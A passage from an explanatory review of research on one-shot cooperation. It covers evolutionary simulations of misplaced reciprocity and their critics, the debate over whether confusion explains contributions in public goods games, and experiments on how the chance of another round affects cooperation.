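| 16% | 10 rounds | 2.72 | 0.84 | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 1.19 | 0.93 | 47% |

The inequality implies that an agent should either always cooperate or never cooperate, but the population with a 7% chance of error ended up in between. This is probably because the gain barely exceeds the cost at that error rate, so selection was too weak to overcome random mutation.

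Delton and colleagues ran 3,000 simulations of this kind, varying the benefit, the length of repeated games, the proportion of one-shot games (from 10% to 90%) and how far the cues overlapped. The conditions in which agents failed to evolve cooperation in games they believed to be one-shot were mostly those in which cooperation in repeated games would also have failed. Making the two kinds of game easier to tell apart had surprisingly little effect. The results were weaker but still held when agents who meant to cooperate accidentally defected one time in twenty and their partners never forgave them.

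In a second set of simulations, Delton and colleagues fixed the motive and let the belief evolve. Agents always defected if they thought a game was one-shot and always cooperated if they thought it was repeated, but they inherited how much evidence they needed to decide. With the same modest benefits, they evolved to be very hard to convince that a game was one-shot. They cooperated in about 60% of one-shot games and defected in only 1% of repeated games.

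### What the simulated agents want

The two sets of simulations match the two meanings of "misplaced reciprocity" in the opening section. Agents whose beliefs evolved are mistaken about the facts, while those whose motives evolved simply want to cooperate. Delton and colleagues suspect that selection worked on both belief and motive. They think generosity may be a basic part of human nature, rather than something culture adds to a scheming one.

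Most participants say they believe the experimenter's assurance that a game is one-shot. Delton and colleagues reply that the mental process behind such a statement may differ from the one that decides whether to cooperate. This is plausible, but it makes the error version hard to refute, because a participant's report that she understood the game no longer counts against it.

Laboratory games also give players much stronger evidence that they will meet only once than a 16% chance of error suggests. If a player thought there was a 1% chance of meeting her partner again, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, repeated games would have to average more than 51 rounds before cooperating was worthwhile. Human relationships can last that long, so the argument survives, but it depends on much longer relationships in the past than the headline results do.

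The design of the simulations also matters. Agents whose motives evolved cooperated with the same probability in every game they classed as one-shot, so they treated a partner who was almost certainly leaving for good like one who had a 45% chance of staying. Agents whose beliefs evolved defected when the evidence was strong enough, in about 40% of one-shot games. They might well have defected in a laboratory too, if they believed the experimenter.

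### Whether a bad start can be repaired

In the simulations, an agent that defects in the first round defects in every later round. McNally and Tanner (2011) objected to this in a letter, *Flexible strategies, forgiveness, and the evolution of generosity in one-shot encounters*. They argued that a real person could start cautiously, notice that the other party was still around, and begin to cooperate. If the other party was forgiving, the cautious person would lose little by starting that way.

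In the ten-round example, suppose a hesitant player defects in the first round against a tit-for-tat partner and cooperates from then on. The partner retaliates in the second round, and both cooperate from the third. Compared with cooperating from the start, she gains 1 in the first round and loses 3 in the second. With a 90% chance of a second round, her expected net loss is 2.7 − 1 = 1.7, compared with 17 for permanent defection. Opening with cooperation is now the better choice only if the chance of a lasting relationship is above 37%, so a player who puts it at 16% should defect in the first round.

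In *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) conceded that cooperating first might have a smaller advantage if defectors could change their ways, but maintained that selection would still favour it. The example supports this for a player who knows that the relationship will last. For one who thinks it probably won't, selection pushes the other way unless the benefits are large (with *b* = 10, she breaks even at an 11% chance that it will last). They also replied that a hesitant strategy can't be a model of human behaviour, because people are generous on the first move. People often are, but the simulation was supposed to explain that generosity.

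Zefferman (2013) tested the objection with simulations in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*. He rebuilt the version of the model in which beliefs evolve and reproduced the original results. When he replaced permanent defection with a strategy that defects once and then repents, one-shot cooperation became less common. In a further treatment, the repentant defectors stopped cooperating for good if a partner later defected on them, and 5% of the population started with a form of tit-for-tat that retaliates only after two defections in a row. One-shot cooperation then virtually disappeared under all 750 combinations of conditions. Agents evolved to defect in the first round even when they had strong evidence that the game was repeated.

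Forgiveness has this effect because a partner who overlooks a single defection lets every newcomer cheat once without punishment. A player who defects once against him keeps her *c*, receives his *b*, and then gets full cooperation for the rest of the relationship. Once enough players do this, those who cooperate in the first round give up *c* only for the others' benefit.

Delton and Krasnow (2014) answered in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*. They pointed out that in the treatments where one-shot cooperation vanished, the best opening move was to defect even if the relationship was certain to last. An agent there loses nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a single meeting, so their theory also predicts defection. They added that they had taken the evolution of reciprocity for granted, as the leading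 advocates of cultural explanations do, rather than trying to explain it.

This is a good reply to Zefferman's most dramatic result, but it doesn't answer the milder one. If a player's tit-for-tat partner can be won back, she gains by cooperating at the start when she knows the relationship will last, but she shouldn't do so when the chance of that is 16%. Krasnow and Delton later claimed that cooperation is worthwhile in likely one-shot meetings whenever it is worthwhile in repeated ones. That is true when a bad first impression is hard to repair, but not in general. Whether it was hard for our ancestors to repair one depends on how they treated newcomers who held back at first, and we can't learn that from simulations.

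Zefferman argues instead that a child who learned the local pattern of behaviour would do at least as well as one born to cooperate, and usually better. Game theorists have long known that if a game is repeated often enough, almost any pattern can be stable, as long as players refuse to cooperate with anyone who departs from it. Groups with different histories would therefore have settled on different patterns, some of them generous to strangers and some not. This is the theory of learned norms from the last section, with repeated play explaining why groups differ.

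Zimmermann and Efferson (2017) made two other criticisms of the model in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*. First, they found that the evolved behaviour matches what an unbiased, rational agent would do, so the theory does not need a special bias towards treating strangers as future friends. The inequality shows why this is plausible, since a player who knows the odds and the payoffs exactly will cooperate at 16%. Second, agents in the model can't change course when they learn more about how long a relationship will last. When Zimmermann and Efferson relaxed this restriction, one-shot cooperation no longer evolved reliably.

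### Whether people can tell

Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich raised an older objection, that people know when they are in a one-shot game. Raihani and Bshary report two arguments for it. The first is that hunter-gatherers probably met strangers they would not see again, when they traded or feuded with other groups, and so had reason to learn how to handle such meetings. The second is that people today cooperate less when their choices are anonymous, when they won't meet a partner again, or when the relationship is about to end. Even fish seem to adjust their cooperation to the likelihood of meeting again.

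These facts are a problem for the view that the human mind cannot register a one-shot meeting, but they do little damage to the argument from unequal errors. That argument predicts that people will tell one-shot games from repeated ones and still cooperate more in one-shot games than would benefit them if they were certain the game was one-shot. Delton and colleagues let as many as 90% of their games be one-shot, and their agents also cooperated less in one-shot games, defecting 40% of the time, compared with 1% in repeated games. Testing the prediction would require knowing how much the prospect of another meeting should change behaviour, which depends on ancestral odds and benefits that nobody has measured.

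Some psychologists also see one-shot cooperation as misplaced reciprocity, but they trace the habit to daily life instead of the distant past. This explanation, discussed in a later section, doesn't require any assumptions about hunter-gatherers.

### Repetition, rivalry and ambiguous reciprocity

All of these models assume that meeting repeatedly can produce cooperation. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) challenges this assumption. Fehr is a co-author, so the challenge comes in part from the rival side of the debate, but the simulations count just as much against a simple theory of group competition.

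They replaced the prisoner's dilemma with a game in which people can cooperate by degrees. Each of two players has one unit of money. The first transfers any part of it to the second, and the experimenter's rule doubles the transfer. The second then sends back any part of his own unit, which also doubles. If both transfer everything, each ends with 2. An agent inherits an opening transfer and a response rule, which sets how much it gives after receiving any particular amount. Efferson and colleagues distinguish three main kinds of rule:

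- An **escalator** gives more than it received, where there is room to. Two escalators who keep meeting end up transferring everything.
- A **de-escalator** gives less than it received. Two of them end up transferring nothing.
- An **ambiguous reciprocator** gives more than it received when the amount was low and less when it was high. Two of them settle somewhere in the middle.

In the repeated interactions scenario, agents live in 40 groups of 24, move between groups, and play only within their own group. Populations typically evolve towards escalation and generous opening transfers, but then ambiguous reciprocators cause cooperation to collapse.

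A made-up example shows how. A strict escalator returns 0.2 to a partner who gave nothing, and a lenient one returns 0.9. Both return the maximum of 1 to a partner who gave 1, and their responses rise evenly in between. An ambiguous reciprocator returns 0.3 to a partner who gave nothing and 0.7 to one who gave 1, while a de-escalator returns half of whatever it got. The table gives the net gain per exchange once a pair's behavior has settled, for a rare newcomer and for established players meeting each other.

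| Newcomer | Established players | Newcomer's gain | Established players' gain | Does the newcomer spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous reciprocator | Strict escalators | 0.74 | 1 | No |
| Ambiguous reciprocator | Lenient escalators | 1.25 | 1 | Yes |
| De-escalator | Ambiguous reciprocators | 0.56 | 0.5 | Yes |

Lenient escalators, unlike strict ones, can't defend themselves. But while everybody is an escalator who opens generously, everybody transfers everything, so leniency never shows. Selection therefore can't remove it, and the population drifts towards leniency by chance, which lets ambiguous reciprocators invade. De-escalators then displace them, and once de-escalators are common, they earn nothing from each other. Letting pairs meet 1,000 times instead of 100 made almost no difference, and neither did quadrupling transfers instead of doubling them.

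Most earlier models ruled this out by giving agents too few strategies. When Efferson and colleagues imposed a similar limit, allowing rules only to escalate, de-escalate or copy, cooperation evolved and persisted. They see no biological reason for the limit, since an ambiguous rule requires an agent to remember only the partner's latest move.

Efferson and colleagues deliberately left out uncertainty about whether a game is one-shot, which is central to Delton and colleagues' argument, because they reasoned that cooperation should have its best chance when relationships really do last. Their result therefore doesn't challenge the step from repeated to one-shot cooperation, but it undermines the assumption that repetition alone is enough for cooperation to evolve. Delton and Krasnow could answer, as they did to Zefferman, that people evidently do reciprocate in lasting relationships, however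 that came about. Efferson and colleagues would agree, but deny that repetition alone explains it.

In the group competition scenario, every game is one-shot. Agents play one game inside their group and one with a member of a neighbouring group, using a separate strategy for each, and neighbouring groups sometimes compete. The richer group is more likely to win, and its descendants replace the loser's. Cooperation usually doesn't spread, even though cooperative groups are richer. Migration makes groups alike, so competition has few differences to act on. Migrants may also take the gains from cooperation with them before the groups compete. A cooperative group that wins may next compete with its own cooperative descendants, over whom it has no advantage. Cooperation evolved only when migration was low, the richer group almost always won, and migrants moved before playing, so that a group kept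 what its members had earned. If any one of these conditions failed, little or no cooperation evolved.

The **joint scenario** combines the two, with repeated games inside groups and competition between them. Cooperation inside groups then evolves under a wide range of conditions, often at levels far above the sum of what repetition and competition achieve separately. Repetition leads the population to generous escalation but can't sustain it. Competition removes the groups in which generosity has begun to decay before the decay can spread. This works even though differences between groups make up only 4% to 7% of the variation in strategies, because competition only has to favor one of two patterns that repetition has already made possible.

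In the joint scenario, agents evolve to open generously and escalate with members of their own group, and to give little and de-escalate with outsiders. Players in an experiment in Papua New Guinea, described in a later section, followed the same pattern. Krasnow and Delton complained in 2016 that theories of group selection had perhaps never produced a distinctive prediction that experiments confirmed, but this may be one.

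The joint scenario still relies on misplaced reciprocity. Its agents never play a one-shot game with a member of their own group, so to explain why people cooperate in such games today, Efferson and colleagues have to assume that a sense of shared membership triggers behaviour that evolved for repeated dealings. Cosmides and Tooby's followers believe this too, but they disagree with Efferson and colleagues about what else had to happen for that behaviour to evolve.

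The assumption also leaves cooperation in anonymous laboratory games only partly explained. A player who knows nothing about her partner could just as easily assume the partner is an outsider, and the simulated agents give outsiders little. Raihani and Bshary make the same point about cultural group selection. Students recruited on one campus may well assume that they are playing with members of their own group, but this is a guess, since experimenters seldom ask them.

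## The view that laboratory cooperation is mostly confusion

When Fehr and Charness infer motives from one-shot games, they assume that players can easily find the choice that earns the most money. Maxwell Burton-Chellew of the University of Lausanne and the Oxford biologist Stuart West think that many people who play the public goods game don't find it, at least at first. On their account, a typical player wants to make money but can't see how, so she contributes a middling amount. She gradually learns from her earnings that contributing loses her money, and she contributes less.

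Opponents of the confusion view attribute the decline in contributions to conditional cooperators who lose patience with free riders. A falling average fits both accounts, so the two sides have had to look for other evidence.

The mistake that Burton-Chellew and West have in mind is to think that a player's best choice depends on what the others do. It is a natural mistake, because some group projects do work that way. Suppose villagers are collecting money for a bridge, and the builder will start work only if they raise enough. A selfish villager should pay if her share will complete the sum, and keep her money if the others are giving too little. In the four-player public goods game, however, each token a player contributes loses her 0.6 whatever the others do.

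Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, asked 616 participants in Lausanne whether someone who wants to maximise her earnings in a single round should base her contribution on what the others contribute. The participants had already made eleven paid decisions in the game, but only 25% correctly answered no. Another 53% said yes, 19% said sometimes and 3% did not know.

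### The strategy method

A player who contributes little may be selfish, or she may be a conditional cooperator who expects little from the others. In 2001 Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr devised a procedure, the **strategy method**, that removes the guesswork about her expectations:

1. Each player chooses an ordinary contribution, from 0 to 20 tokens, without knowing what the others will do.
2. She then fills in a table with 21 rows, one for each average amount the others might contribute (0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20). In each row she writes what she would contribute in that case.

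Either decision may determine what a player earns, so she has a reason to take both seriously. Researchers then sort players by their tables. A free rider writes zero in every row. A conditional cooperator writes larger numbers as the others' average rises, and a perfect one copies the average. Some players' entries rise and then fall, and a few follow no obvious pattern.

About 60% of players across several continents are conditional cooperators. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, used the method with a wider range of incentives and classified a quarter of their participants as a distinct group of "strong" conditional cooperators.

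Either a concern for fairness or confusion about the game could produce these tables. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a player who dislikes being ahead strongly enough would match what the others give. A selfish player who thinks she is in something like the bridge collection would also write larger numbers as the others' average rises. The form may encourage this, since someone who sees 21 boxes, each labelled with a different average, may suppose the experimenter wants different answers.

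### Partners who cannot benefit

A player who contributes to help the others has no reason to do so if the others are computers. Houser and Kurzban's *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002) compared 20 Arizona students who played in groups of four with 32 who each played with three computers. Everyone had 50 tokens in each of ten rounds, and each token in the common project paid 0.5 to every member. Before each round, the students who played with computers learned how much the computers would contribute and that their own choices could not change it.

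Students contributed 52.8% of their tokens with humans and 28.6% with computers. Houser and Kurzban concluded that confusion accounted for 54% of contributions in the ordinary game. In the first round, students contributed 62% with humans and 46% with computers, but in the last round they contributed 51% and 14%. By the same calculation, confusion accounts for about three quarters of contributions with humans in the first round and about a quarter in the last. Since contributions fell further with computers than with humans, Houser and Kurzban thought that declining confusion could explain the whole decline in the human groups.

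The human groups stayed together for all ten rounds, so some students may have contributed to encourage the others rather than out of confusion or kindness. Their final contributions were also unusually high for this kind of game. On the other hand, students may have given to the computers for reasons other than confusion, such as not wanting to look greedy or wanting to save the experimenters money. Houser and Kurzban mention both motives and assume that they made little difference.

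Two later studies, one of them by Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West in 2016, used the strategy method with computer partners. Conditional cooperators were about as common in them as in other researchers' studies with human partners. But the two studies had only 40 and 72 participants, and no participant filled in the table for both kinds of partner.

Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, had 845 people complete the strategy method twice, once for a human group and once for computers that would contribute at random. They classified 76% of participants as conditional cooperators with humans and 69% with computers. The average entry was 34% of the tokens for humans and 30% for computers.

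Someone who understands the game and cares about fairness should match human partners and give computers nothing. Only 7% of participants did this. Another 9% gave nothing to either, and 65% were conditional cooperators with both. For some participants, the experimenters had already filled every box with a zero, so giving took effort as well as money. Of these, 70% still changed at least some of the zeros for the computers.

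A person who gives money to a computer may understand the payoffs but cooperate out of habit, or because she has absorbed a norm so thoroughly that she follows it even with a computer. Burton-Chellew and colleagues accept that this is possible, but reply that if cooperative instincts misfire with computers, they could also misfire with anonymous strangers, so economic games would still not measure how much people care about others. That is a fair reply to anyone who infers preferences directly from contributions. But it gives no reason to prefer the confusion explanation to the theory of misplaced reciprocity, which predicts such misfires.

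### Learning from earnings

Burton-Chellew and West also wanted to know how people would play if they could not understand the game. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (2022) describes a method in which participants put virtual coins into a "black box", which returns coins according to a formula that includes an element of chance. The box is really a public goods game, and the element of chance is what the other players contribute. Participants don't know that other people are involved, so they can't be trying to help them.

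In the original experiment, contributions started at 40% to 50% and fell to about 15% by the sixteenth round, much as they did when people knew they were playing a public goods game. But similar averages don't establish a similar cause, because people who are guessing and a mixture of generous and selfish people would both tend to start in the middle. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) also compared play in a limited-information environment with the standard game, but it reports the opposite conclusion, that simple learning could not produce the dynamics usually attributed to conditional cooperators.

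The speed of the decline is a more demanding test. A player can learn from her earnings only if her own choice visibly affects them, and in a large group the others' contributions swamp the effect. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, published in 2021, measured how much of the possible variation in a player's earnings she controls. Suppose that there are *N* players, each with an endowment of 1, and that each unit contributed pays *r* to everybody. Contributing everything costs her 1 − *r*, and the others can add at most *r*(*N* − 1) to her earnings. Her influence is therefore

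(1 − *r*) / [(1 − *r*) + *r*(*N* − 1)].

In the four-player game with a return of 0.4, this is 0.6/1.8, or one third. Burton-Chellew and West then ran three black boxes with different levels of influence, for 16 rounds each.

| Players | Return | Influence | Contributions in the black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | Fell from 46% to 15% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | Ended just over 50% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | Ended just over 50% |

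With little influence, participants apparently learned nothing in 16 rounds. They did learn something in 40 rounds, by the end of which average contributions were down to 5.4 coins out of 20 in the twelve-player game and 6.2 in the three-player game with a return of 0.8. (In the longer experiment, computers that played at random replaced the hidden humans.)

Burton-Chellew and West then looked for the same pattern in 237 ordinary public goods games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants. Contributions started at 49% on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. They fell faster where players had more influence over their earnings, as the learning theory predicts. Influence mattered less when players could see what their groupmates earned, presumably because they could then notice that free riders did better.

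Burton-Chellew and West tested rival theories in which altruists react to unfairness or are more patient when contributions do more good, but none fitted the data as well. These theories assumed that the proportion of conditional cooperators is the same whatever the group size or return, whereas in the Fehr-Schmidt formula it depends on the return. A player is willing to match others' contributions if her dislike of being ahead, *b*, is at least 1 − *r*, so she needs a *b* of 0.6 when the return is 0.4 but only 0.2 when the return is 0.8. More people should therefore cooperate when the return is high, which might well make cooperation last longer. The formula is harder to reconcile with the effect of group size, because a larger group is more likely to include a free rider, yet contributions fell more slowly in larger groups.

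In games with a return above 1, each token earns the contributor more than it costs, so selfish and generous players should both contribute everything. In ten such experiments with 255 participants, contributions started at 66% of the maximum and rose only slowly. Spite or confusion could explain that, but a concern for fairness can't.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin tested the learning theory more directly by varying what players saw after each of nine rounds. Contributions fell from 49% to 18% when players saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% when they saw only their groupmates' contributions. Players who understood the game could have worked out their earnings from their groupmates' contributions, so showing them their earnings shouldn't have made a difference. But it sped up the decline even in groups that already saw the contributions.

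Burton-Chellew and Guérin also say that seeing others' contributions had a small or negligible effect, since contributions fell only 0.9 points per round faster in groups that saw them than in groups that saw nothing. This finding is less secure because only 21 groups saw nothing, and the margin of error runs from a slightly slower decline to one 2.2 points per round faster. The effect could therefore be as large as that of information about earnings, which sped up the decline by 1.5 points per round in groups that already saw contributions.

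Learning alone does not easily explain the **restart effect**, in which contributions jump back up when players finish a series of rounds and the experimenter announces another series. If contributions had fallen only because players learned that contributing loses money, they should stay low after the restart. The usual explanation is that conditional cooperators are giving each other a second chance.

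In experiments by researchers who favor the confusion view, the jump disappeared when players could not see each other's contributions, and so could not influence each other. It persisted when players knew that their partners were computers programmed to copy human decisions. The researchers concluded that the jump comes from a mixture of strategy and mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. Altruism doesn't easily explain the result with computers, but it fits the result with hidden contributions better, because someone who sincerely wants to get a group cooperating again also has less reason to contribute first if nobody can see her do it.

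### Telling players the answer

If people contribute because they don't know that contributing nothing pays best, they should contribute less when somebody tells them. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, tested this with 93 students in Munich, who played in groups of three with a return of 0.5. All of them received standard instructions, and about half also read a paragraph explaining that they would earn the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others did, and why. It added that the group would earn the most if everybody contributed everything, and that anyone who contributed more than the others would end up with less than them.

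| | Standard instructions | With the answer explained |
|---|---|---|
| Free riders | 12.5% | 17.8% |
| Conditional cooperators | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Ordinary contribution, strategy method (out of 20) | 9.23 | 8.02 |
| Average contribution over ten rounds (out of 20) | 9.14 | 7.47 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and Granulo and colleagues conclude that confusion about the best strategy is unlikely to explain why people cooperate. But their experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. They calculate that the smallest fall in the ordinary contribution they could have reliably detected was 3.81 tokens, about 40% of what people gave under standard instructions. The observed fall was 13%, and 18% over ten rounds.

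More importantly, students who had read the explanation still gave 8 tokens out of 20. The confusion theory can account for this only if they failed to absorb a plain statement of the answer. That is possible, since the explanation did not significantly improve their comprehension test scores, which averaged 81% with it and 75% without.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, combined better training with computer partners. In two experiments, participants had to answer ten control questions correctly before they could play. When then asked how much a player should contribute to maximise her own benefit, 2.5% of participants in one experiment and 4% in the other answered wrongly. Participants contributed significantly more with humans than with computers, and the mix of free riders and conditional cooperators also differed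 significantly. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences play a crucial role when people play with humans, and suggested that people who contribute when playing with computers may be following social norms.

### The exchange of 2024

Two groups of critics replied within months. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that Wang and colleagues had also asked the 2016 study's question of whether a player's best contribution in a given round depends on what the others contribute. Even after the training, 74% of participants in the second experiment got it wrong.

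Wang and colleagues had dismissed this question as not directly relevant to whether people misunderstood the game. In their own question, they told participants that the others had contributed a total of 30 tokens and asked how much to contribute in that case. Strømland and colleagues argue that anyone who understands the game should answer both questions correctly. A participant might, for instance, know that the game is one-shot but wrongly believe that her contribution can influence what the others contribute in the same round.

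Strømland and colleagues have the stronger argument. Someone who thinks it best to contribute nothing when the others give 30, but something when they give 60, would pass Wang's question without understanding the game. About three quarters of participants failed the older question in both Lausanne and the Wang experiment, despite the different training. That question may be hard for reasons that have little to do with the payoffs, since it asks about a general rule in abstract words. But Burton-Chellew and Guérin found that people who answered it wrongly were more likely to give money to computers, so it does measure something that affects behaviour.

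Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that Wang and colleagues could not show that their training had reduced confusion, because they had no comparison group with ordinary training. They also noted that people contributed substantially to computers in the Wang experiments. In an earlier study of 2,042 people by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström, about 40% failed a question similar to Wang's, though they too had passed a quiz beforehand. Many people in that study also answered wrongly when asked which choice was best for the group.

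Confusion can also make people give less, which complicates the view that it explains most cooperation. A confused selfish player can only give too much, but a generous person who doesn't realise how much her tokens help the others may give too little. Clearer instructions could therefore raise some people's contributions and lower others', and the average might not show either change.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *Reply to Strømland et al* that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. They took much the same position in *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*. This is sensible advice for running an experiment, but it doesn't help interpret decades of results from experiments that trained their participants less.

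People's own reports of whether they understood are not much help either. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* found that only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the decision. In Lausanne, when asked for the best strategy, 3% admitted they did not know and 72% chose a wrong answer. The participants in the one-time games also contributed no more when contributions brought larger benefits. That is odd behaviour for people who understand the benefits and care about them, though random choices don't explain it, because the contributions were not spread evenly.

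### How much each side can claim

Shen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality*, separated concern for a partner from uncertainty about what the partner will do. Their participants played 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and never met the same partner twice. Cooperating cost a player 1 and gave her partner 3, while defecting earned her 1 and cost her partner 1. People cooperated 14.3% of the time with ordinary partners and 32.8% of the time when they knew that their partners would always cooperate. A separate group, who knew that their partners were bots that would always cooperate and gained nothing, cooperated 17.3% of the time.

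Participants defected about two thirds of the time even when their partner was certain to cooperate, which is hard to reconcile with a general wish for equal outcomes. But roughly half of the cooperation that such partners received depended on their being people. This may overstate the effect of facing bots, because the group that faced them scored lower on a measure of concern for others and may have been less generous to begin with. Shen and colleagues took the measurement after the game, however, so facing bots may instead have lowered the scores.

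Dividing cooperation with computers by cooperation with humans gives a rough idea of how much cooperation would remain if nobody benefited from it.

| Experiment | With humans | With computers | Computers as a share of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burton-Chellew and colleagues, strategy method | 34% | 30% | 89% |
| Houser and Kurzban, first round | 62% | 46% | 74% |
| Shen and colleagues, partners who always cooperate | 32.8% | 17.3% | 53% |
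| Houser and Kurzban, last round | 51% | 14% | 27% |

Confusion can explain at most the share of cooperation in the last column, which is between half and nine tenths among people with little or no experience of the game, the usual participants in one-shot experiments. Some of that share is probably habit, norm-following or a wish to look decent rather than a misreading of the payoffs, because people in Munich kept contributing after reading that it would cost them money. Fairness could explain the rest, which is as little as a tenth in the strategy method. The rest is nearly three quarters by the end of the Houser and Kurzban experiment, but the students there may also have been cooperating strategically with groupmates they had played with for ten rounds.

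These figures apply to games in which a player has to work out how her choice combines with other people's. The dictator game has no multiplier and no other contributors, so a dictator who gives away $3 of her $10 almost certainly knows that she has $7 left.

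## How far cooperation falls when there is no future

People who keep the same partner may cooperate partly because they expect to benefit in the next round. Experimenters can measure this effect by removing the next round. Cooperation then falls a long way, by an amount that depends heavily on how many such games the players have already played.

### Varying the chance of another round

A selfish player who knows which round is the last has no reason to cooperate in it. If everybody foresees this, nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters avoid the problem by ending the game at random. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó had someone roll a four-sided die after each round to decide whether play would continue. His 198 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played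 prisoner's dilemmas in which the chance of another round was 0, 1/2 or 3/4. No student met the same partner in more than one game.

| Chance of another round | Cooperation in the first game | In the seventh game | Average from the fourth game on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one-shot) | 26% | 6% | 9% |
| 1/2 | 28% | 30% | 27% |
| 3/4 | 40% | 44% | 38% |

In the first game, one-shot players cooperated about two thirds as often as players with a 3/4 chance of continuing. By the seventh game, the last that every student reached, one-shot players cooperated an eighth as often.

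Another 192 students played games of exactly one, two or four rounds, which match the average lengths of the randomly ended games. Once they had some practice, 35% cooperated in the first round of a four-round game and 11% in the last, close to the 10% who cooperated in a one-shot game. In the randomly ended games that lasted four rounds on average, 35% were still cooperating in round four. So the students' cooperation depended on whether another round might come, not only on the length of the game.

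They also responded to how much that next round was worth. Call the payoff for mutual cooperation *R*, for defecting on a cooperator *T* and for mutual defection *P*. Suppose a player's partner cooperates until she defects and never cooperates again after that. If the chance of another round is *d*, cooperating throughout earns her *R*/(1 − *d*) on average, while defecting earns *T* once and *P* in every later round. Cooperating pays if

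*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs. Partners could sustain mutual cooperation only if the chance of another round was at least 0.54 under the first set, or 0.45 under the second. A chance of 1/2 was therefore high enough only under the second set, where both partners cooperated in 19% of rounds, compared with 3% under the first.

### What experience does

Earlier experiments had found much smaller effects. In one from 1978, raising the chance of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9 raised first-round cooperation only from 19% to 36%. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pool data on 2,415 participants from 15 papers in their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. They attribute the smaller effects to a lack of practice, because the early participants played just one repeated game under each condition. For the 1978 payoffs, they estimate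 that the same increase in the chance of another round raises cooperation from 49% to 62% in a player's first game, but from 20% to 81% by the fifteenth.

When the chance of another round is below the threshold, a player gains by defecting even on a partner who would punish her forever, so cooperation cannot be an equilibrium. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students at New York University play between 23 and 77 repeated games each. In one version, the chance of another round was 1/2 and the threshold was 0.72. In games that began in the first ten rounds of the session, 29% of students opened by cooperating, compared with 5.5% in games that began between rounds 111 and 120. Cooperation fell to the level of one-shot games even though about half of these games went on to a second round.

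Cooperation is not guaranteed even when the chance of another round is above the threshold. When that chance was 3/4 and the threshold was 0.72, students opened by cooperating 26% of the time over the whole session. With the same chance and the highest payoff for mutual cooperation, they did so 85% of the time.

In all six versions, a student was more likely to start by cooperating if her previous partner had started that way. The 5.5% therefore comes from students who had met many defectors, and some of those students might have cooperated if more of their partners had.

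### Partners and strangers

An older design compares stranger matching with groups of partners who stay together. Partners cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma. Dal Bó cites a 1993 experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller that found this in ten-round games. He also cites one by John Duffy and Jack Ochs, in which partners with a 0.9 chance of another round cooperated 55% of the time and strangers 6%.

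Public goods results are less tidy. In 1988 Andreoni reported that strangers contributed more than partners, the opposite of what a strategic motive predicts. Several features of the game could hide or reverse the expected gap:

- The game usually ends after a known number of rounds, so a selfish player who reasons backwards from the last one contributes nothing in either condition.
- A player can punish a free rider only by contributing less, which hurts everybody else in the group.
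- One stubborn free rider can sour a fixed group for good, while a stranger who has just met one can hope for a better group next time.
- Many participants play a single series of rounds, and with that little practice the future has only a small effect even in the prisoner's dilemma.

The last point has the best support, and the idea that fixed groups sour is mostly conjecture. But the future may also matter less in public goods games generally. Dal Bó reports that when Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal ran a public goods game with a 0.9 chance of another round, the contribution rate was 40%, compared with 29% in one-shot games.

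Some "strangers" in these experiments also meet again. In *Perfect and Imperfect Strangers in Social Dilemmas* (Ghidoni, Cleave and Suetens, 2018), 218 participants in Tilburg played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Some drew a random partner each round from a fixed set of four people, and others from a fixed set of six. The rest were perfect strangers, who never met the same partner twice and whose past partners never met each other. Cooperation was 30% in the sets of four, 16% in the sets of six and 18% among perfect strangers. The sets of four were about 20 points ahead in the first round, before anyone had experience to react to, and the lead was gone by the last round, as you would expect if people cooperated in the hope that others would return it.

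Ghidoni and colleagues found a similar gap across 23 public goods treatments. Contributions were about 15 points higher where the chance of meeting a groupmate again in the next round was above 0.2. A stranger condition with a small pool therefore overstates one-shot cooperation and understates the gap between partners and strangers. A small pool can't by itself explain why strangers would contribute more than partners.

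### What moves cooperation in a single game

One-shot cooperation varies a good deal even among practised players. Across the six sets of payoffs in the 2016 survey, between 5% and 42% of players cooperated in their seventh one-shot game. Researchers have tried to explain such differences with three measures, where *S* is the payoff of a lone cooperator:

- **Risk**, (*P* − *S*)/*P*, is the proportion of the mutual-defection payoff that a player loses by cooperating with a defector.
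- **Temptation**, (*T* − *R*)/*T*, is the proportion of the lone defector's payoff that a player gives up by cooperating with a cooperator.
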